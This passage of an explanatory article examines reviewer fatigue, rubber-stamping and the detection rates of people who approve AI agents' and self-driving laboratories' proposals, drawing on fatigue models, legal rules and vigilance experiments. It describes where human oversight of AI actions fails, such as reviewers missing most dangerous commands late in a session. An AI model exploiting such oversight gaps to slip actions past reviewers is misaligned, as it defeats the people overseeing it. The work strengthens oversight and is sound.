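# Reviewer fatigue and rubber-stamping when people approve many machine proposals

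## What it means for a person to approve a machine's proposals

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines run them, and the results guide the next choice. The obvious safeguard is to have a scientist accept or refuse each experiment before the machines start. This is ordinary supervision when there are only a few proposals a day. But a standard laboratory plate can hold 384 wells, each a separate experiment, and software can propose contents for all of them before a person has read the first few. Reviewing each proposal for five minutes would take the scientist 32 hours, and even thirty seconds each would take more than three hours. One plate is also a small job compared with the protein campaign that used OpenAI's GPT-5, which filled many plates.

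People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little direction, have the same trouble with commands and code changes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who face a stream of intermediate steps "generated faster than they can meaningfully review them". At some volume, users may start rubber-stamping, which means approving without an examination that could have led to refusal. It is hard to test whether this happens, or whether people would catch more faults if they reviewed less often but for longer, without first settling what an approval is supposed to be.

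### What one sign-off covers

The approval unit is whatever a single sign-off authorizes. It can be one experiment, a plate, a round (everything the machines run before the software next analyzes the results), or a campaign (a series of experiments towards one objective within a stated budget). A campaign of five rounds, each with four plates of 96 wells, contains 1,920 experiments. It needs 1,920 sign-offs if the scientist approves each experiment, 20 if they approve each plate, five if they approve each round, and one if they approve the whole campaign. With twenty hours for review, the scientist would have about 37 seconds per experiment, an hour per plate, four hours per round, or all twenty hours for the campaign.

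But review catches different faults at each level. A reviewer looking at one well can notice two reagents that should never be mixed, but can't tell that the plate lacks control wells. A badly chosen objective is a fault of the whole campaign, and each of the 1,920 experiments may be sound on its own. In a self-driving laboratory, a person approving a campaign also can't check the later experiments in advance, because earlier results will determine them. That person instead approves the campaign's aim, its methods and a set of limits (permitted reagents, a maximum temperature, a budget), and trusts something else to keep each experiment inside those limits.

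Regulators' general advice allows either choice. In a checklist on automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends that oversight be proportionate to risk. It suggests formal and fail-safe processes where the risk is high and lighter ones where it is low. By that standard, a laboratory could reasonably approve a whole round of buffer solutions at once but approve each well individually when the experiment involves anything explosive.

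### What a sign-off is for

A laboratory wants its reviewer to stop proposed experiments that are dangerous, wasteful, or unable to answer the question even if they run perfectly. The reviewer's approval should also settle who is responsible for the result.

The last of these is easy to establish on paper but hard to achieve in practice. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers are morally responsible only if they have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, and control their own actions. A signature provides none of these conditions, and there is some evidence that people notice when they are missing. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker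 causal link between themselves and the crash. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, not about how many faults they catch. Still, a laboratory that collects hundreds of signatures a day to know who is answerable may be collecting them from people who don't think they decided anything.

None of this depends on the software having aims of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI", a system that explains data and answers questions but pursues no goals. In their research cycle the system keeps a probability for each theory that might explain the data so far, and it generates experiments likely to tell those theories apart. People then run them. The score for an experiment is its expected information gain, the average over theories and outcomes of

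log [ p(outcome | theory, experiment) / p(outcome | experiment) ],

which is large when the theories disagree sharply about what will happen. Toxicity and price do not appear in it. An experiment to find the temperature at which a mixture ignites could score very well.

Bengio and colleagues put a second check on the generator, a "guardrail" that estimates the probability that a proposal would violate at least one plausible reading of a safety rule and rejects the proposal if that probability is above a threshold. If it performed as they hope, it would save human reviewers a good deal of work. People would still have to write the rule and pick the threshold, and a check for harm wouldn't reject experiments that are harmless but pointless. They also concede that a system that only answers questions still affects the world through its users' decisions. That effect is about as direct as it can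 be when a scientist runs whatever experiments a predictor suggests.

### When an approval means something

An approval is informative only if there was a real chance the reviewer would refuse. For that, the reviewer must be able to understand the proposal, have time to examine it, and be able to refuse it.

Sterz and colleagues hold that overseers understand a system well enough if they know what it is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. A chemist can meet that standard for a proposed reaction without knowing why the software proposed it rather than a similar one.

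Legal and philosophical accounts tend to imply, rather than state, that an overseer needs enough time. Sterz and colleagues focus on attention. If watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind must wander, they say the overseer lacks the necessary self-control, through no fault of their own. The law firm DLA Piper explicitly lists time among the things an overseer must have, along with authority, competence, independence and information. At high volume, time is the first of these conditions to fail, and it's also the easiest to check. For example, someone who approved 384 experiments in ten minutes spent an average of about a second and a half on each.

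A reviewer may lack the power to refuse even when the screen has a "refuse" button. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a situation where nobody acts on what the overseer does. In a laboratory, for example, the robot might begin mixing before the request appears, or the software might resubmit a refused experiment in the next round with one digit changed. A milder and probably more common case is a system where accepting takes one click but refusing requires a written justification.

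A reviewer can meet all three requirements and still approve every proposal, so Sterz and colleagues add a fourth, that the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Approval rates are a poor measure of rubber-stamping because careful and careless reviewers can approve the same share of proposals. Suppose software makes 1,000 proposals and 10 are faulty. A perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves 99%. A reviewer who refuses 10 at random also approves 99%, but catches only 0.1 faults on average. Someone who approves everything has a rate of 100%, just one percentage point higher.

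In general, if *b* is the base rate of faults, *d* the detection rate (the share of faulty proposals the reviewer stops) and *f* the share of sound proposals the reviewer wrongly refuses, then

approval rate = 1 − *bd* − *f*(1 − *b*).

If 1% of proposals are bad (*b* = 1%) and reviewers never refuse a good one, a reviewer who catches every bad proposal approves 99% of the total, and one who catches none approves 100%. So a figure such as the 97% approval rate recorded for AI agents' commands is little evidence of how well reviewers catch bad commands unless we also know how many of the commands were bad.

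Green (2021) notes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that European and British data protection bodies have warned that if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, the decision should count as fully automated. This test is wrong because it would fail the perfect reviewer in the example above and reward anyone who refused a few good experiments a day just to appear independent.

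A high approval rate can show that review is failing if the base rate of faulty proposals is known independently. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are faulty and the reviewer approves 99%, only 10 proposals were rejected, so the reviewer stopped at most 10 of the 100 faulty ones. To learn the base rate or measure detection directly, a laboratory needs extra checks, such as slowly re-examining a random sample or placing seeded faults (known errors) among the real proposals.

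### Five ways for attention to fail

"Reviewer fatigue" refers to any decline in the quality of review as the number of items grows. It has several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The remedies below are inferred from these causes, which doesn't show that they work in practice.

| Cause | What goes wrong | When it should appear | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Capacity falls with hours worked | Late in a session, easing after rest | Breaks and shorter shifts |
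| Habituation | The same prompt, seen repeatedly, draws a weaker response | After many similar prompts, whatever the hour | Fewer prompts, or prompts that differ when the risk differs |
| Overload | The item holds more than a person can keep in mind | From the first item, if it is large enough | Smaller or clearer items, or more reviewers |
| Automation bias | The machine's output replaces the reviewer's own checking | From the first item, even when the reviewer is fresh | A judgement formed before seeing the machine's |
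| Pressure to keep up | The reviewer could find the fault but cannot afford to look | When the queue grows or a deadline nears | Different targets, and machines that wait |

Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. This sounds more like habituation than tiredness. If so, a short break won't help much. Mitchell and colleagues also discuss how people who hand work to a machine for long enough lose some of the skill they need to check it, which neither rest nor a redesigned prompt would fix quickly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this loss an irony of automation in 1983.

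Green divides automation bias into errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, where they follow bad advice against the evidence in front of them. He cites research in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output, so warning reviewers about it is a weak remedy.

These distinctions matter when choosing the approval unit. Moving from 1,920 sign-offs to one should reduce habituation, because little repetition remains. It should also ease the pressure to keep up, provided that the laboratory actually replaces the many short reviews with a long one. But it could make overload worse, and there is no obvious reason for it to reduce automation bias, since reviewers may defer to a fluent forty-page campaign plan as much as to a one-line proposal, or more.

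### Overriding an alert and approving a proposal

Much of the best-recorded evidence on how people respond to repetitive warnings comes from hospitals, where prescribing software interrupts clinicians with alerts that they mostly dismiss. A clinician who overrides an alert is rejecting the machine's advice, which is the opposite of what a laboratory reviewer does by rubber-stamping a proposal. If clinicians suffered mainly from automation bias, they would obey their alerts, so a high override rate can't be taken directly as evidence that laboratory reviewers will defer to software.

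The clinician and the scientist may both be taking the quickest way back to work. Dismissing the alert lets the clinician finish the prescription, and clicking "approve" lets the scientist start the plate. On this account, their choices depend heavily on the layout of the task and hardly at all on what the machine recommends. A laboratory could test this, at least in principle, by making refusal the one-click default and asking for a short reason with every approval. If approvals dropped sharply while the proposals stayed the same, many of the earlier approvals had been made for convenience. If approvals barely changed, trust in the software or the quality of the proposals would be the better explanation.

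Convenience alone can't explain how people review a machine's proposals, since they lean different ways in different jobs. Green compares police with judges. London officers using live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches correct as actually were. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, often by detaining defendants whom the algorithm recommended for release. Neither pattern looks much like people choosing the easiest option. The judges may be thinking of which mistake would end up in the newspapers. A laboratory would therefore need to ask how a wrong approval and a wrong refusal would each affect the reviewer personally before assuming that reviewers will err towards approval.

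### What the law asks, and whether people can do it

The best-known legal rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. The article sets no minimum time per decision or maximum number of decisions per person. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, but for remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

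The rule does not yet apply, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed its start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Even then, it will not cover many laboratories. Article 2(6) (in the text held by the law database ETO AGORA) exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Under Recital 25, other AI used in research remains subject to the Act, so a general-purpose model that picks experiments is not exempt just because it is used in research. But Article 14 would apply to that model only if it also counted as high-risk, and choosing which reaction to run next usually would not make it so.

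Green disputes the assumption behind such rules that people can provide the oversight they require. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen insist on human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. He argues that most of the evidence suggests people cannot do what any of the three requires. They tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases, and explanations of the output can raise their trust in it even when it is wrong. Governments often use an algorithm because it predicts better than the person now asked to check it. The policies then cause harm by making a flawed system look safe and shifting the blame to the person overseeing it. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system and the chief of police all blamed the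 investigators.

The objection is strong, but it applies only partly to a laboratory. Green was writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, and most of the evidence concerns predictions about people that a reviewer cannot look up, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Some laboratory questions are similar, such as whether a catalyst will work, but anyone who knows the chemistry and takes the time can spot many faults by inspection. Even among government algorithms, Green cites an exception in Pennsylvania, where staff using a child-welfare screening tool overrode many of its errors.

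The part of Green's argument that does carry over is that an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. Mitchell and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI agents, that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they can realistically do it at each decision point. A laboratory could gather evidence that its oversight works fairly cheaply, by seeding a few plates with known faults, giving them to its reviewers at the pace the machines will set, and counting how many faults they miss.

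## Models of how detection changes with the number and size of reviews

A laboratory could measure how well its present reviews work by seeding faults and counting the misses. But to predict what would happen if reviewers handled five times as many proposals, or if each review covered a whole plate, it needs a model of how detection changes with the number and size of reviews. Several researchers have modelled the effect of number, using fatigue curves that they mostly chose rather than measured. Their models are still useful for working out what would have to be true for fewer reviews to be better.

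### A reviewer who wears out

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a person who approves the actions of an AI coding agent. A program called the guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. It lets actions with low scores through and escalates the others, meaning that it sends them to the person. The person's reliability, the chance of stopping a dangerous action, is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)),

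where ℓ is the number of reviews the person has done and C is the person's capacity, the number of reviews before quality starts to drop. With C = 25, the person catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review. It reaches 50% at the 50th review and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% however long the session goes on.

If faults fall at random places in the queue, the average detection rate is the average of r over the session. In a session of 100 reviews, reliability is 100% for the first 25, averages 59% over the next 40, and is 20% for the last 35. That gives (25 + 23.6 + 7) / 100, or about 56%. In a session of 500, the last stretch is 435 reviews long and the average drops to about 27%.

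The person who reviews all 500 proposals still catches more faults in total than someone who reads the first 100 and approves the rest unread. If 1% of the proposals are faulty, the first person catches about 1.4 of the five faults on average, and the second about 0.6. On this curve, an exhausted reviewer is still a fifth as likely as a fresh one to catch a fault. So reading fewer proposals helps only if the method of choosing which ones to read is better than chance.

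In Turan's simulation, a guard chooses which agent actions to escalate to a person. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, deliberately including many hard cases, and counted 83 as dangerous because they needed a person's approval or should never run. With a reviewer capacity of 25, escalating 64% of all actions let the fewest dangerous ones through, at 42%. Escalating everything let 57% through, because safe actions had used up the person's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrived. With a capacity of 50, the best escalation rate was 72%, which let 22% through, compared with 39% under full escalation.

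Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to real people, so the result follows from the assumption and is not evidence for it. The curve also starts from a perfect reviewer, so the shares that get through are lower bounds. Real reviewers may start far below perfect. In the test that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes, people stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

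The labels are also somewhat doubtful. Turan had AI models label the same 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers, and their agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A laboratory has more faults that everyone would recognise, such as a volume too large for the well.

### Earlier models of fatigue and capacity

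Turan credits both main ideas to earlier work on "learning to defer", in which software learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. The tiring reviewer comes from FALCON, a system that Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built to take account of how many cases the person has already handled. Their simulated person gets better for a short while, then declines along an S-shaped curve:

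w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(ρ − ρ₀)]),

where w is accuracy, ρ is the number of cases handled, ρ₀ is the point of steepest decline and k is the steepness. In one example the person starts at 90%, climbs to 100% early in the session and then sinks towards 70%.

FALCON beat four other ways of dividing the work on four sets of images. A mix of human and machine decisions beat leaving every case to either one when the people tired, but not when their accuracy stayed high. All the people were simulated, although Zhang and colleagues ran one test with a curve from real radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms.

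That decline is much gentler than Turan's, which greatly affects whether it is worth screening proposals before a person reads them. Say a program picks 20 of 100 proposals for a person to read and approves the other 80 itself. On Turan's curve, the person catches every fault among the 20, but only 56% of the faults when reading all 100. Screening therefore catches more faults if the 20 contain more than 56% of them. If the radiologists' detection rate falls in a straight line between the reported figures, a person catches about 77% of the faults in the first 20 proposals and 72% when reading all 100. The 20 would then have to contain 94% of all the faults for screening to break even. A laboratory whose reviewers tire as slowly as those radiologists has little to gain from giving them fewer proposals to read, unless its screening program is excellent.

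The idea of limited capacity comes from *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024). Its system, DeCCaF, assumes that workload doesn't affect a reviewer's error rate, but caps the number of cases each reviewer can take from a batch, which is all the cases that arrive in a set period such as a day. It estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case, then assigns cases to minimise the cost of errors within the caps. With teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, it cut that cost by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. Alves and colleagues point out that balancing work over a month is different from balancing it daily. A reviewer who can easily manage 480 proposals a month may be unable to manage 384 on the day a full plate comes in.

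A cap also needs a rule for when proposals exceed it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. If the load exceeds the maximum, the system has to slow down, pause its low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

These models don't establish how much one review should cover. Turan's formula includes the number of reviews but not their size, so a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would perform perfectly on six reviews whether each covered one well or a whole campaign. Zhang and colleagues also assume that every case tires the person equally, which they list as a limitation. Comparing approval units requires a model in which larger reviews take longer and are prone to their own kinds of error.

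### An illustration of review size

The numbers in this example are invented. A reviewer has a 40-hour week, or 2,400 minutes, for 480 proposals. Each review begins with a set-up time *s*, in which the reviewer opens the files, recalls the aim of the work and figures out what is about to happen. The remaining time goes on examination. If a proposal has a fault, *t* minutes of examination find it with probability

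1 − exp(−*t*/10),

so ten minutes find 63% of faults and twenty find 86%. With *m* reviews in the week, each proposal gets *t* = (2,400 − *ms*) / 480 minutes.

In the first case, the reviewer handles proposals one at a time, with a set-up time of three minutes for each. Each proposal gets five minutes in total, which leaves two for examination, so the detection rate is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%. Set-up takes up 1,440 of the week's 2,400 minutes.

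If the reviewer instead handles the same proposals in six reviews of 80, with an hour of set-up for each, set-up takes only 360 minutes. That leaves 4.25 minutes to examine each proposal, and detection rises to about 35%. Combining the reviews further would add little. Even a single review of all 480 proposals with no set-up time would allow five minutes each and raise detection only to 39%.

But a larger review can hide individual faults. The reviewer may see a summary and a colour-coded plate map, on which a well with the wrong solvent looks like all the others. If the larger review hides a share *h* of the faults, detection falls to (1 − *h*) × 35%, which equals the 18% from single reviews when *h* is about 48%. Above that, reviewers catch fewer individual faults in larger reviews than in single ones, even though they give each proposal more than twice as much examination.

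The break-even point depends on how hard the faults are to find. The table replaces the 10 in the formula with other average search times and keeps everything else the same.

| Average search time for a fault | Detection, 480 single reviews | Detection, six reviews of 80, nothing hidden | Hidden share that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 86% | 99% | 12% |
| 10 minutes | 18% | 35% | 48% |
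| 60 minutes | 3% | 7% | 52% |

Single reviews already work well for easy faults, and a larger review does worse if as few as one fault in eight is hidden by its size. Larger reviews find twice as many of the very hard faults, but that is still only 7% of them, which is a weak safeguard. The laboratory would probably do better to use the reviewer's week for something else, such as a test run.

All of the gain in this example comes from saving set-up time, and there may be simpler ways to do that. If the laboratory sorted the queue so that similar proposals followed one another, the reviewer wouldn't have to start from scratch each time. If that cut the set-up for a single review from three minutes to 45 seconds, a reviewer taking proposals one at a time would also have 4.25 minutes to examine each and would find 35%, with nothing hidden. The reviewer would still have to make 480 separate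 decisions, with whatever fatigue that causes.

Adding Turan's curve shows roughly how much that fatigue could matter. Suppose the reviewer does 96 single reviews a day and recovers fully overnight. Average reliability is then about 57% of a fresh reviewer's, and detection in the single reviews falls from 18% to about 10%. If fatigue doesn't affect the six large reviews, they can hide 70% of the faults before they lose their advantage. That assumption is too generous, because each large review lasts six hours and forty minutes and hardly anyone is still fresh by the end.

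### Where the assumptions come from

The exponential formula has some support. *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) uses an exponential curve to relate effort to the chance of finding a software defect, on the reasoning that testers try the obvious cases first and then make slower progress. The model also allows for defects that a given technique cannot find, however long anyone applies it. The hidden share *h* represents the same kind of limit. For example, a reviewer who spends an extra hour on a plate map still can't catch a problem with the solvent if the map leaves the solvent out.

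*Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search* (2017) provides some evidence from people too. It fitted detectability in a visual search experiment with the curve α(1 − exp(−β*t*)), which climbs quickly at first and then levels off at α. Detectability there measures how well people tell images with a target from images without one, not the percentage of faults they find. The viewing times were also short (400 milliseconds in one condition), so the result supports the shape of the curve but is little help in estimating how many minutes a protocol needs.

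The set-up times are more doubtful. An hour for 80 proposals is 45 seconds each, which assumes that they share most of their background. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of discovery through AI, models the resources needed to check a candidate as a fixed amount plus a part that can grow faster than the candidate's length. The work of reviewing a plate could likewise grow faster than the number of proposals on it. Eighty proposals contain 3,160 pairs, and a reviewer who has to consider how wells affect their neighbours has far more to check than one who reads each proposal separately. If set-up for each large review took four hours instead of one, the time left to examine each proposal would fall back to two minutes and large reviews would lose their advantage.

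### Reading only part of a large review

So far the reviewer has given every proposal some attention. Many reviewers of large documents will check a few items instead and approve the whole if those look fine. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out what such a spot check is worth for AI-generated texts, which they treat as collections of separate claims. If a text has *n* claims of which two are false, and a perfectly accurate checker examines *b* of them at random, the chance of missing both is

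(*n* − *b*)(*n* − *b* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

With five checks, a bad text of 10 claims passes 22% of the time, and a bad text of 80 claims passes 88% of the time. Simulated checks on sets of real claims from a fact-checking benchmark gave the same percentages. Bańka and Chudziak also calculate that if half of all texts were sound before checking, a pass would raise the probability that a text is sound from 50% to 82% for 10 claims, but only to 53% for 80.

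To keep that probability at 80% or above, the checker has to examine 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. Combining items therefore does no harm if the checking grows in proportion, since eight separate texts of 10 claims would also need 40 checks. It does harm when a laboratory replaces eight short reviews with a single review as short as each of them. Because it is tempting to count that as time saved, a laboratory that moves to campaign review should probably set a minimum number of proposals to read in full.

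The reviewer could choose those proposals by skimming instead of at random. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) models a reader with limited attention who skims many records, then verifies a few thoroughly. In the laboratory example, the reviewer could skim all 480 proposals for one minute each and spend 20 minutes on each of the 96 most suspicious. Three of those 20 minutes go to set-up, and the other 17 are enough to find about 82% of the faults in that group. To match the 35% from six large reviews, the skim would have to put 42% of all faults into the group. Choosing the group at random would put 20% of them there, so the skim has to be about twice as good as chance. That seems fairly easy to achieve, but anyone who adopts this plan should check that their skim achieves it.

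### Faults that no single proposal contains

So far, each fault among the 480 proposals has been in a single proposal. Faults in the whole set, such as missing control wells, favour reviewing the proposals together. *Stratified randomization controls better for batch effects in 450K methylation analysis* describes a comparison of chemical marks on DNA in lean and obese people. In one of its two groups of samples, the researchers plated the lean people's samples first and the obese people's afterwards. No single sample was faulty, but differences between chips could be mistaken for differences between lean and obese people.

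*Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned* describes a more serious case, in which a study compared gene activity in two ethnic groups. Akey and colleagues later found that most of the European participants' data came from two years before the Asian participants'. This gap probably caused more than 4,000 apparent differences between the groups.

A joint review makes such a flaw easier to see, as long as the documents include the order and dates of the runs. In a list sorted by sample name, the flaw could be as hard to see as in 480 separate forms.

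Even a few shared flaws shift the break-even point. If one fault in ten is shared, and single reviews never find shared faults while joint reviews find half of them, single reviews find about 16% of all faults. In the original example with a ten-minute search time, the six large reviews could now hide 64% of the individual faults, up from 48%, before finding fewer faults overall than the single reviews. This calculation counts a flawed layout as one fault, the same as one bad well, but the layout should count for much more if faults are weighted by the number of experiments they waste.

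Other shared flaws are visible in every proposal, such as a reagent past its expiry date. Single review has an advantage with these flaws because the reviewer gets 480 chances to notice them. If the reviewer spends two minutes on each proposal, the formula gives an 86% chance of finding the flaw within the first ten. That assumes each look is independent of the last, but a reviewer who doesn't know that the reagent is unstable won't learn it by reading more proposals. Bańka and Chudziak list correlated errors among their model's omissions.

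### When one large approval is wrong

Detection rates also don't measure how much harm a missed fault does. If 1% of the 480 proposals are faulty and single reviews stop 18% of those, the laboratory wastes about four experiments a week. Suppose it approves whole campaigns of 480 instead, that 5% of campaigns have a fatal flaw in their aim or limits, and that the reviewer stops 80% of those. One campaign in a hundred then wastes all 480 experiments, an average of just under five per campaign. The two averages are close, but a laboratory can recover from four wasted experiments every week much more easily than from the loss of a whole campaign, which may have used up tissue that it can't replace. A mistake in the temperature limit may also do more serious harm than wasting experiments.

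An approval with more at stake needs stronger evidence. In Bańka and Chudziak's model, if accepting a sound object gains *V* and accepting an unsound one loses *L*, accepting is worthwhile only when the probability that the object is sound is at least *L* / (*V* + *L*). When a bad approval loses four times what a good one gains, that threshold is 80%. When it loses nine times as much, the threshold is 90%, and the number of checks required in their example with two false claims rises from 40 out of 80 to 53.

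The laboratory can also limit the loss by checking the work partway through. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models how often a person should confirm an AI agent's work on a task with many steps. In the model, a mistake makes every later step wrong until the person notices, finds the first bad step and has the agent redo the work from there. Frequent checks take time, but so do long searches and repeated work, and the paper's algorithm picks the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time. In the paper's example of a five-step task, the agent gets each of the first two steps right 70% of the time and is more reliable after that. Once the person has verified the first step, the algorithm schedules checks after the second and third steps, and then none until the end.

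In a test with 48 people supervising a simulated agent, participants finished 13.54% faster with the method than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred it. These results don't show whether people missed fewer faults, and the model assumes that a person who checks a step always judges it correctly. Still, the structure fits a campaign well because each round depends on the ones before it. If someone catches a flaw after the first of five equal rounds, a fifth of the experiments are lost, and the reviewer has results to look at as well as a plan.

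### What a laboratory would have to measure

To replace the invented numbers with real ones, a laboratory would need at least these:

- the detection rate at different points in a session, for each reviewer
- set-up time for a single proposal, for similar proposals in a row and for a joint review
- detection as a function of examination time, including the level at which it stops rising
- the share of individual faults that the documents for a joint review leave out or obscure
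- the proportion of faults that belong to the set as a whole, and the cost of missing each kind

Ordinary records supply only some of the data these models need. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each item, how often reviewers override the system, and whether they catch seeded errors.

Engineers have long measured how well inspectors detect flaws in metal parts by giving them parts with known flaws. For *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) generated X-ray images of a weld with 105 simulated cracks in total and zero to three in each image. Five inspectors each viewed the images twice, in random order. From the hits and misses, Xia and colleagues estimated a curve of detection probability against crack depth. Engineers often summarise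 such a curve by the flaw size that inspectors find 90% of the time.

Most of the variation came from differences between the cracks, although the inspectors also differed appreciably. A laboratory should therefore seed many different faults, because showing every reviewer the same wrong solvent would mostly measure how visible that one mistake is. Xia and colleagues also separate two reasons for a miss. A tight crack can vanish from the image if its angle to the beam changes by a few degrees, and then even an attentive inspector can't see it. Alternatively, the crack is visible but the inspector's attention lapses. To tell hidden faults from overlooked ones, the laboratory could give a few fresh reviewers the joint documents and unlimited time. The faults that none of them find are probably hidden.

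A few seeded plates could identify a reviewer who misses nearly everything, but comparing two approval units requires more of them. A laboratory would need about 110 faults under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 18% from one of 35% at the usual 5% significance level, and more if the faults vary as much as the cracks did. At a fault rate of 1%, a week's 480 proposals contain about five faults, so each arrangement would need about 22 weeks. Denser seeding would shorten the trial, but people may search less carefully when faults are rare, and the trial would then overstate the detection rate under both arrangements.

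## Experiments on monitoring, rare faults and machine advice

The fatigue curves in these models were mostly guesses, but psychologists have been measuring how well people catch rare events since the 1940s. Their experiments can separate causes that a laboratory's approval records would mix together, such as long sessions, rare faults and trust in the machine. The participants watched clock dials or searched luggage and X-rays, so the causes probably apply to reviewing proposed experiments better than the percentages do.

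### Detection over a long watch

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth simulated the radar task with the Clock Test, in which participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial one step per second and reported each time it skipped a step. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, puts the rate at 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one movement in a hundred.

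Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book. Participants who took a 30-minute break after the first half-hour recovered completely.

Accounts differ on whether encouragement helped. In one condition, participants got a telephone message after an hour asking them to try harder, and Shalev reports a sharp improvement. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute the improvement to the interruption and say that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. If they are right, occasional interruptions would help reviewers more than a memo telling them to concentrate.

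Later studies mostly found a decline of the same shape, usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Turan's assumed curve is quite different, staying flat at first and falling only later. If laboratory reviewers behave like people watching a clock, most of their decline will come in the first half-hour, and a four-hour session will not be much worse than a two-hour one. Breaks would then matter more than the total number of proposals in a day.

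The loss may also be smaller than commonly thought. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals and concluded that the loss due to attention was small. Declines were larger for moving signals, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. Teichner also judged that none of the studies was acceptable by strict standards, partly because few had established how well people could detect the signal before the watch began.

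*Vigilance and Target Detection* cites experiments in which people caught fewer signals when more items went by per minute, even with the share of signals held constant. So a laboratory that doubled its reviewers' pace should expect them to catch a smaller share of the faults, even if faults were just as common.

The evidence on complexity is inconsistent. In one experiment people watched three displays at once, and their detection began falling from the first signal. In others they watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. It's hard to tell from these results whether a chemist would stay alert longer than Mackworth's participants just because a proposed reaction is more interesting than a pointer.

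### Watching a machine that behaves consistently

Most of Mackworth's participants had only the clock to watch. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 participants had several tasks at once. Over four 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation, they tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. They were also supposed to notice any malfunction the routine missed.

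For some participants, the automated routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions the routine missed. Some of the constant routines had low reliability and some had high, so the comparison shows the effect of steady versus changing reliability rather than of its level.

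When monitoring was the only task, the effect disappeared and people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This is perhaps the most useful result here for choosing an approval unit. Mitchell and colleagues point out that someone using an AI agent has to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's steps, and a scientist who approves wells between other jobs is in the same position. Setting aside an afternoon to review a whole plate or campaign is closer to the condition in which people did well. But a laboratory could also set aside an afternoon for single approvals, so the result supports setting aside time for review more than reviewing in large batches.

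*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reports that complacency also affects experts and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

### When faults are rare

A skip on Mackworth's clock was over in a second, whereas a proposal stays on the screen until someone decides. In a 2005 study, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner gave participants as long as they wanted to search cluttered images, similar to X-rays of luggage, for tools. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

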